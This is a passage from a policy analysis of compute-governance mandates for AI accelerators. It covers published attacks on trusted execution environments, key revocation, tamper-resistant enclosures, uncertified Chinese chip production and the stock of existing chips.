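|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD security processor, 2021 | Keys that sign attestation reports, from three processor generations | About $42 | Physical access to the processor | AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
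| WireTap, 2025 | An Intel attestation key | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and other signing keys from protected programs on AMD machines | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | The root secret of AMD's Milan processors | None beyond the server | Full control of the server's software | AMD's expert saw no need for action |

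The attack's low cost is the most worrying part. Chuang and colleagues spied on a server's memory traffic using second-hand parts, for less than $1,000. They note that earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Once the equipment is ready, the attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual essay, or three according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

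At 15 minutes per key, one person could extract 2,400 keys in 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. If an equally quick attack worked on accelerators, the labour would cost very little compared with the $14.4 million profit in the earlier smuggling example. Giving each chip its own key limits what a thief gains from each extraction, but it won't deter a smuggler if extraction takes so little work.

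The 2021 attack let someone buy any processor of a suitable type, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a trustworthy server without having access to that server. A chip register should make this harder. A cloud customer usually accepts a reply from any genuine processor, but an inspector with a register can insist on a reply from a particular chip at a particular site.

Shen and Qin's result weakens the case that physical security will be enough. AMD's expert replied that their attack depended on an older flaw that the company had already disclosed, and *AMD SEV-SNP* describes that flaw as patched. But the flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change, and an owner can reinstall the old firmware that exposes it. AMD's patch was supposed to leave such an owner with an outdated key, but an owner who has the root secret can compute the key for any version, including ones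 AMD hasn't released.

Some attacks forge reports without extracting a key. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers that needs no physical access and succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. This kind of flaw is easier to recover from than key extraction, because the attacker has no key to keep signing reports with after AMD corrects the firmware.

### What TEE.fail meant for NVIDIA's GPUs

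Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs with no hardware protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. They forged the Intel processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

This worked because a customer using NVIDIA's confidential computing has to trust two chips, the central processor and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected cloud software, explains that trust in the whole machine depends on the central processor. The processor's report is supposed to show that the customer's program is protected and connected to the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that ties the two chips' reports together by putting the GPU's report inside the processor's signed report. That stops someone from swapping the GPU report after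 signing, but a forger with the processor's key can put any GPU report inside before signing.

An accelerator mandate should leave the central processor out of the chain of trust as far as possible. The accelerator should sign its own location replies and activity logs, and the inspector should check those signatures directly, so that a key stolen from an Intel processor would be of little use.

Accelerators also have a physical advantage. The 2025 attacks worked by reading the traffic between a processor and separate memory modules, whereas an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is inside its package. An attacker would probably have to open the package to read that traffic, which is harder and riskier. But NVIDIA doesn't claim that its design can withstand such an attack.

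### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, which designs processors for other companies to make, gave a similar answer about the Battering RAM attack.

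This is defensible for an ordinary cloud service. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger would struggle to attach anything to a server there, and Google would lose a lot of business if its own staff did it.

Others think the exclusion defeats the purpose of the technology. Wombatech (2025) quotes a security specialist named Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would rule out physical access "when it's the entire point". Customers often buy these features so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine.

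Moore's objection is much stronger under a chip mandate, because the chip's owner is the suspect and also employs the guards. A government therefore can't treat a vendor's ordinary security certificate as evidence that a chip will keep its key from its owner. It has to require testing against physical attacks by the owner.

### Finding and revoking a stolen key

A signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one, so detection needs other evidence. If replies signed with the same key come from Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen at the same moment, somebody has copied the key. But a careful smuggler will keep the real chip off any network inspectors can see, so they will receive replies only from the device holding the copied key.

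Inspectors therefore need to check a random sample of the registered chips in person. They should connect each sampled chip only to their own equipment while it signs, because otherwise a hidden server could produce the signature for an empty case.

Researchers will find many of the flaws, and the regulator should hear about them as early as the vendor does. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. That delay may be sensible while a vendor prepares a fix, but inspectors unaware of the flaw would have kept accepting reports that might have been unreliable.

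Once the authority knows that a key has been stolen, it adds the certificate's serial number to a signed revocation list. Inspectors' software downloads the list and rejects any certificate on it. At 20 bytes per serial number, a list of a million chips takes up 20 megabytes, so size is no obstacle. An inspector with an old list could accept a certificate that has since been revoked, so each list should carry an expiry date, and the software should not approve anything after that date.

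Revoking a key also casts doubt on the chip's earlier reports. If the authority revokes a key in June, the thief may have been using it since January. Inspectors should treat every report the chip has made since its last physical examination as unreliable.

Some older designs have no way to recover from a stolen key. Buhren and Krachenfels found that AMD's first protected servers used a fixed key that nobody could revoke, so even a firmware update couldn't restore security after a theft. A mandate should bar any chip whose certificate can't be effectively revoked.

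**Short-lived certificates** reduce the reliance on lists. If each certificate lasts 30 days and the chip has to request a new one before it expires, the authority can revoke a chip by refusing to renew its certificate. A million chips would send about 33,000 requests a day, or fewer than one every two seconds, which an ordinary server can handle. But a thief with the key can also request renewals, so short lifetimes help only if renewal requires something the thief lacks, such as a recent inspection or a key that exists only in newer firmware.

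### Renewing keys after a firmware fix

AMD's later processors try to provide such a key by tying it to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret for version 255 and hashes it once for each version between that and the current firmware. Version 4's secret is hashed 251 times and version 3's 252 times. A thief with version 3's secret would have to reverse a hash to obtain version 4's, which nobody has a practical way to do.

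This lets the authority recover in an orderly way. Suppose AMD releases version 4 on 1 March to fix a flaw that exposed version 3's keys. Owners have until 1 April to install it, after which the authority renews certificates only for version 4. The last 30-day certificate for version 3 therefore expires on 1 May. Honest owners who update on time can keep working throughout, and the thief's copies of the version 3 keys stop passing checks by 1 May.

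Deriving a new key for each firmware version fails if the thief has the root secret, as in both the 2021 and 2026 attacks, because he can then compute each new key as easily as the chip can. Buhren and Krachenfels suggested mixing in a hash of the firmware, so that altered firmware would produce a useless key. But then even a harmless update would change the key and require a new certificate.

NVIDIA's H100 already derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, so a stolen attestation key would be out of date once the firmware changed. But *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the chip's permanent device identity key certifies each new attestation key. A thief who had the identity key could therefore certify as many new attestation keys as he liked.

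The authority also has to know that a new key comes from the right chip, so an inspector has to be present when the chip creates it, as with Caliptra's spare fuses.

If the flaw is in the circuit, re-certifying the chip with a new key won't help, because an attacker can extract that key too. Intel has said it can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail by updating the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that insecure AI chips may need replacing. Because new accelerators are expensive, most governments would probably try closer supervision first.

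The blockchain companies that relied on Intel's keys did much the same. The Ritual essay found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so. It also describes a planned Intel feature that lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates old statements. Under a mandate, an inspector should sign instead, because a dishonest operator would sign for a chip it had sold.

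### Chips that are offline or whose owners refuse

Inspectors use the revocation list, so it doesn't have to reach the chip. An isolated military data centre can therefore stay offline while inspectors bring the current list and collect signed replies in person. Its chips would need certificates that last longer, perhaps six months instead of 30 days, and inspectors would have to visit more often because an extracted key could stay usable for longer.

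Revoking a chip's key stops the chip from passing checks, but an owner who refuses an update or a visit still has a working accelerator unless the design also makes firmware expire. After a deadline, the regulator should treat the chip as missing, keep any deposit and refuse to let the owner buy more. These penalties should work on a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but they would have little effect on a state that had already bought all the chips it wanted.

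### Two copy-protection systems

The film industry has faced a similar problem with its own customers, who had the players at home and plenty of time to extract the keys. Its two best-known copy-protection systems fared quite differently.

AACS, the copy protection system for Blu-ray discs, could shut out individual players. Each new disc carried data that approved players used to work out the disc's key, and the industry could prepare that data so that it didn't work for players whose keys had been stolen. In early 2007 hackers extracted keys from WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a computer. The industry revoked the keys within months, and WinDVD users had to install an update to watch new films.

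AACS recovered slowly. Discs already in the shops stayed unprotected, and one company was selling software that could copy the new discs before they went on sale. Revocations did reach offline players, because they came on the discs that customers wanted to watch. A regulator could similarly attach revocations and security fixes to software updates that accelerator owners want anyway.

HDCP, which protects video on its way from a player to a screen, also had revocation lists. It was weak because the licensing body calculated every device's keys by adding up entries from one secret table. Suppose the table's entries are A, B and C, and three devices have the keys A + B = 5, B + C = 9 and A + C = 8. Anyone who collects all three keys can work out that A is 2, B is 3 and C is 6, then calculate the keys for any other device. In 2001 researchers showed that keys from about 40 devices would be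 enough to reconstruct the real table.

In September 2010 somebody published the table online, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed it was genuine. This made revocation pointless, because anyone could calculate a new set of valid keys whenever the industry blocked an old one. Later versions used different cryptography, but people with older screens had to replace them to benefit.

Accelerators need independent random keys, so that someone who steals 40 of them learns nothing about the others. Recovery from a theft should also work better than it does under AACS, the copy protection used on Blu-ray discs, because a copied film stays useful forever, whereas a stolen chip key loses most of its value once inspectors stop accepting it.

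### A hundred keys or one shared key

Suppose a designer has sold a million accelerators at $30,000 each. In one case, each chip has its own key, and a thief extracts the keys of 100 chips. In the other, all the chips sign with the same key, and the thief extracts it from one of them.

| | 100 separate keys | One key shared by a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the thief can impersonate | 100 | 1,000,000 |
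| Honest owners' chips that fail after revocation | At most 100 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Inspector time to re-certify, at 200 chips a day | Half a day | 5,000 days |
| Cost of replacing the chips | $3 million | $30 billion |

If each chip has its own key, the authority can revoke all 100 the same afternoon and hardly anyone else will notice. If the chips share a key, it has to choose between accepting replies that anyone could have forged and rejecting a million chips, nearly all of which have honest owners. It would probably delay the decision, which would benefit the thief.

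The table also shows why a chip should be able to create a replacement key. Twenty inspectors could re-certify the million chips in about 250 working days. At $500 a day each, their time would cost $2.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the price of new chips. This is possible only if the designer left room for a new secret and the original flaw is fixed.

### Sealing the accelerator

The main proposed defence against physical tampering by the owner is an enclosure around the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects an attempt to open it and erases the keys or disables the chip before the attacker can reach the keys.

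According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, tamper evidence is enough if the aim is to verify what chips have done, because a broken seal would expose a cheat who wants to appear compliant. Enforcing promises about future use requires a tamper response, because a state that has decided to leave an agreement openly won't be deterred by having to break a seal. The enclosure has to stop that state from using the chips without their limits.

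Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 kinds of tamper-evident seals and found that they could defeat all of them quickly with simple tools. Besides looking for damage, inspectors should photograph the random scratches or patterns on each seal and check that they match the photograph at the next visit.

Tamper-responsive devices have a better but mixed record. FIPS 140, the American and Canadian standard for security modules, has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 4, the highest, requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the secrets. IBM's 4758, a plug-in card used by banks, was the first device to reach Level 4, in 1998. Three years later, two Cambridge researchers extracted its keys without breaching the envelope, through a flaw in the banking software that ran on the card.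 In 2008, another Cambridge team defeated the tamper protection of two certified card-payment terminals.

A certificate covers only the device tested and the attacks used in the test. A mandate should therefore require testing the accelerator, its firmware and its enclosure together, and retesting them whenever any of the three changes.

No certified product is close to what an accelerator needs. The IBM cards use a few tens of watts, far less than a Blackwell chip. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures and on-chip tamper protection among the problems that still need research. *Technical Options* gives a rough guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if a regulation required it. On a $30,000 accelerator, 5% is $1,500, which would have to cover the sensors, sealed cooling and extra electronics.

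False alarms could cost more than the enclosures themselves. If 0.1% of a million enclosures went off by mistake each year and destroyed their chips, owners would lose $30 million worth of accelerators annually. If the enclosures only erased the keys, an inspector could examine most of the affected chips and enrol them again. Erasing the keys is the better choice for a scheme that only verifies, but it is too weak for one that enforces limits unless the computing cores are built not to run without the keys.

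## Chips made outside certified plants and chips already in use

A mandate does not cover accelerators made outside certified plants. Its proponents argue that it would miss hardly any chips, because so few plants can make them. That is roughly true of new chips in 2026, but the mandate would also miss the millions of chips that people already own. How much these gaps matter depends on the mandate's purpose. An export-control office can tolerate a few percent of the world's chips outside its scheme, but one hidden data centre could defeat the purpose of a treaty.

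### What Chinese plants make

The largest gap in new production is China, where Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and SMIC fabricates dies for them. An American mandate can't bind either company. A treaty could, but only if China joined and opened its plants to inspectors.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million accelerators. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. On 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI work, the new Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. In total peak speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's to 23 million.

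Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by McGuire, gives a middle case and a deliberately aggressive one for Huawei. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, counts high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors.

| Estimate for 2026 | Whose chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | Huawei | 1 million | Under 3% of NVIDIA's computing power |
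| Epoch AI | Huawei | 1.5 million | Under 4% of NVIDIA's computing power, 6% at most |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Huawei | 2 million | 4–5% of NVIDIA's computing power |
| DIGITIMES | All Chinese vendors | 2.12 million | About 13% of the world's chips |

The last share is much higher mainly because it counts slow and fast chips equally. The definition of a high-end chip matters too. DIGITIMES expects Chinese shipments to grow by 136% in 2026, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, but BTW Media's *China chipmakers take 41% domestic AI accelerator market* puts the 2025 figure at 1.65 million. Nobody can calculate what share of the world's chips a mandate covers until its drafters define which chips count.

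Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while its baseline for the Ascend line needed at most 20,000. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips depend on four sources of memory:

- 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM, probably from Chinese makers
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025
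- 240,000 use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026

The third figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of NVIDIA's output. In its optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would still be small next to what NVIDIA is likely to make by then, but it is about as much computing power as the whole world had around the start of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at just over 15 million. All of Huawei's chips would be outside the scheme. A treaty without China might work for a few years, but it would be a poor long-term plan.

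### Other ways around a certified plant

**States that stay out.** A mandate would cover very few accelerators if Taiwan stayed out. A country with no advanced plants could refuse to join without affecting production, but it could still buy and host chips. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that other governments could manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. But if the holdouts had enough untracked chips, tracking everyone else's might no longer be worthwhile.

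**Covert plants** are the least urgent gap. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Barnett says a new manufacturing method might not need huge fabs, but calls this speculative and notes that such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

**Dies packaged elsewhere** have already caused a large leak. A mandate would have covered TSMC and the Korean companies whose dies and memory went into Huawei's Ascend 910C, but not the finished accelerator. Chinese firms had also stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the end of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. The memory makers can't recall those stacks, even if they have the serial numbers.

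China has plenty of packaging capacity. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as experienced packagers, and says export controls don't cover much of the equipment for bonding one die to another. Certifying finished accelerators is therefore not enough. Fabs and memory makers also have to account for every die and memory stack until an approved packager confirms receiving it.

**Chips outside the legal definition** are harder to deal with, because any definition leaves something out. A rule that defined an accelerator as a package containing HBM, or that covered only the plants that join HBM to logic, would miss the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. It would also miss NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with similar speed and no HBM.

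A definition based on speed would catch both, since they score about 8,000 on the American export-control measure, well above the 4,800 limit for data-centre chips. But that limit would also catch the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 that scores about 5,300. Lawmakers can exempt gaming cards by covering only chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, although sellers have some control over how they market a chip.

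Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but warn that such cards could become more useful if training methods need less communication between chips. Better algorithms would have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 accelerators today would need about 370 in three years at the lower rate, and less than one at the higher rate. If the rate is near the top of that range, a definition limited to data-centre accelerators will be out of date before most plants have passed their second audit.

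### Chips that people already own

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper uses Epoch AI's data to examine how many existing chips an inspectorate could find. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China in general and 3.36 million had other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Only 15% of the 20.2 million were in buildings that Epoch AI had identified, though it had looked only for large facilities.

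Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That bound is uncertain because it rests on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a statistical model to divide total sales among owners, based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. "Traced" chips are therefore assigned to owners by estimate, not from a list of serial numbers. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips, so some of these may appear under the name of the company that bought them legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for China. One adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and rented Western chips, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other is based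 on how much computing power China's AI workloads need, and comes to about 2.8 million.

The paper's main argument is that finding hidden chips will become impossible before controlling production does. It considers what an inspector could see as a data centre gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
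| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because far more places resemble them. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, plus millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power as the smallest ones. These comparisons assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

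Controlling production doesn't get much harder if a dangerous project needs only 100 chips rather than 100,000, because the plant records each chip as it makes it. Fab controls would weaken if small, simple fabs could make useful chips, but even those fabs would be larger and easier to find than the data centres using their chips. Barnett also considers tracking new production considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

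The argument is convincing as a comparison, but it doesn't mean that production control will catch every small theft. If a project needs only 100 chips, one dishonest employee can carry them out. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls. They are still right that the stock of old chips is the more urgent problem, because good production control stops that stock from growing, so inspectors have to search for it only once.

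### How long the old chips matter

In *Part II* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) add two delays to reach their total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The first is the one to four years designers would need to change all leading accelerators. The second is the 2.7 to 3.9 years that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier AI development after the new chips launched. They base the second figure on how quickly NVIDIA's newer chips have overtaken its older ones.

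If designers started in January 2027, the new chips would therefore displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne note that displacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would remain a significant share of the total for longer.

Chips are "displaced" when they are no longer much use for training the most advanced models, but they can still run those models. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a warehouse of old H100s could remain dangerous long after frontier developers stopped wanting them.

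In a simple model, the share of old chips falls while the amount of computing power outside the scheme grows. The model starts with one unit of computing power, all of it unmarked, meaning it lacks the required feature. The total doubles every year, nobody retires chips, and 5% of new computing power is uncertified.

| Years after the mandate starts | Total | Unmarked | Unmarked share |
|---|---|---|---|
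| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 53% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.15 | 29% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.35 | 17% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.55 | 8% |

In the first three years, the world adds seven units, and 5% of seven is 0.35. Adding the original unit brings the unmarked amount to 1.35, or about 17% of the total of 8. After *t* years, the unmarked amount is 1 + 0.05(2ᵗ − 1) and its share is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵗ. The share falls towards 5% but never reaches it. After five years, the uncertified chips made since the mandate began (1.55 units) exceed the original stock.

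The 5% figure is reasonable for 2026 if every Chinese plant stays uncertified. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, so all Chinese makers together would produce around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 4.6% of the combined output of NVIDIA and the Chinese makers, and a somewhat smaller share of world output.

Yearly doubling may underestimate growth. NVIDIA's expected 2026 output alone would bring the stock to about 2.5 times its level at the start of the year. If the total grew that fast every year, the unmarked share would fall to 11% after three years, but the unmarked amount would rise to 1.73 units. If the total grew by only half each year, the share would be 33% and the amount 1.12 units. Because faster growth lowers the unmarked share but raises the unmarked amount, a regulator should report both.

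The model also assumes that certified plants can add the feature on the first day. If designers needed two years to prepare new chips, the unmarked stock would reach 4 units before the first marked chip shipped. Three years after the decision, 53% of the world's computing power would be unmarked instead of 17%. Avoiding this delay is a strong reason to begin with identifiers and keys, which chips such as the H100 already have, rather than wait for a new circuit.

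### Dealing with the old stock

Registration should come first because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter. These five companies could therefore register most of the existing stock from their own inventories.

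Inspectors would have to check those declarations. If each can check 200 chips a day, 500 inspectors would need about 200 working days to check all 20.2 million. At $500 a day each, their time would cost around $50 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips. In practice, they could check a random sample of the large companies' chips and spend most of their time on smaller owners.

Registration is much more useful if inspectors also have the foundry's records. If the records list 20 million chips and owners register 18 million, inspectors can ask the last known buyer of each of the 2 million unregistered chips what happened to it. Many will have failed and been scrapped, so owners should keep failed chips until an inspector has recorded them.

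A government can encourage late registration by offering an amnesty, then banning sales of new chips to anyone whose old ones are missing. Neither would do much to persuade a smuggler or a military that doesn't want to disclose its chips. Barnett warns that governments may keep chips at sensitive military sites out of any tracking scheme and stockpile more if they expect a ban. Even an honest government might struggle to prove to its rivals that those sites held no large clusters.

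**Retrofitting** can give registered chips stronger features before they are replaced, for instance by swapping a server's network controller for one that monitors the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think it could be especially important in countries that aren't allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest chips, where old ones will stay in use longer. But at $1,500 per accelerator, retrofitting 20.2 million would cost about $30 billion, and owners would have to hand over their chips. Retrofitting would make most sense for large clusters that will run for several more years. Firmware updates are a cheaper option for other chips whose existing security is good enough.

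**Buying back** a million chips at $15,000 each would cost $15 billion. A trade-in may be better value. NVIDIA's 2026 accelerators average nearly four H100-equivalents each, so an owner could exchange four H100s for one new chip and lose almost no computing power, which small companies and universities might welcome. A government with a secret data centre would keep its chips, so a buy-back would mainly shrink the second-hand market that smugglers could buy from.

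### Stopping uncertified production

Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track. A treaty could require this, but only of the states that signed it. Outside a treaty, the United States can't order SMIC to stop. Halting only the certified plants would backfire, because every new chip would then come from an uncertified one.

Controls on equipment and memory can limit what those plants make, even if the plants don't consent. Epoch AI expects restrictions on lithography machines to keep SMIC from going beyond a 5-nanometre-class process until at least the end of the decade. This limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number, which is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei.

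That advantage is temporary, and Epoch AI expects it to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese makers expand. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current chips. The design is far from mass production, but it shows how determined Huawei is to stop depending on foreign memory. Huawei could also put slower memory in more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR.

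Controls therefore allow a few years for negotiation. They also give China a reason to build plants that don't depend on foreign suppliers, which would be the hardest to bring into a treaty later. One possible bargain would give Chinese plants access to foreign memory or machines in return for certification and inspections. The United States would be unlikely to accept this while it aimed to keep China behind in AI. The bargain would be more attractive if each government mainly feared what the other was building in secret.

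### Whether buyers would switch

Chipmakers object that a mandate covering only some companies would send buyers to companies it doesn't cover. If NVIDIA's chips report their location and Huawei's don't, a customer who values privacy has a reason to buy from Huawei. The scheme would then cover fewer chips, and the companies that complied would lose sales.

The Chinese market shows that buyers can switch chip suppliers when governments push them. Chinese makers supplied 41% of the accelerators shipped there in 2025, according to BTW Media. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that China is pressing for domestic vendors to meet up to 80% of demand. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But American export controls and Chinese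 industrial policy drove most of the switching in China, so it is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to a location check.

For now, the best reply to the objection is that Huawei has few chips to spare. The Straits Times reports that Huawei can't satisfy demand at home and has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. One customer, the AI company DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The other Chinese makers are smaller and also short of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could hold up Chinese cloud companies even if they get enough dies.

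Price is another obstacle, at least for training. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and NVIDIA's B300 about $40,000, and calculates that the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar. A feature that added 5% to NVIDIA's price would hardly change that. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model, so customers who only run models could switch at much lower cost once Huawei can supply them.

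Some governments would pay more to avoid a chip that Washington could switch off, so a mandate that only requires identification and reporting should drive away fewer buyers than one that requires a kill switch. A rule that also applied to Huawei would remove the incentive to change suppliers, which is another reason to include China in the scheme.

NVIDIA's older chips will be the easiest unmarked chips to buy until Huawei has more to sell. If a government announces a mandate a year before it takes effect, anyone who dislikes the feature can stockpile chips without it during that year. The government should therefore keep the notice period short and require plants to record every chip they make from the day of the announcement.
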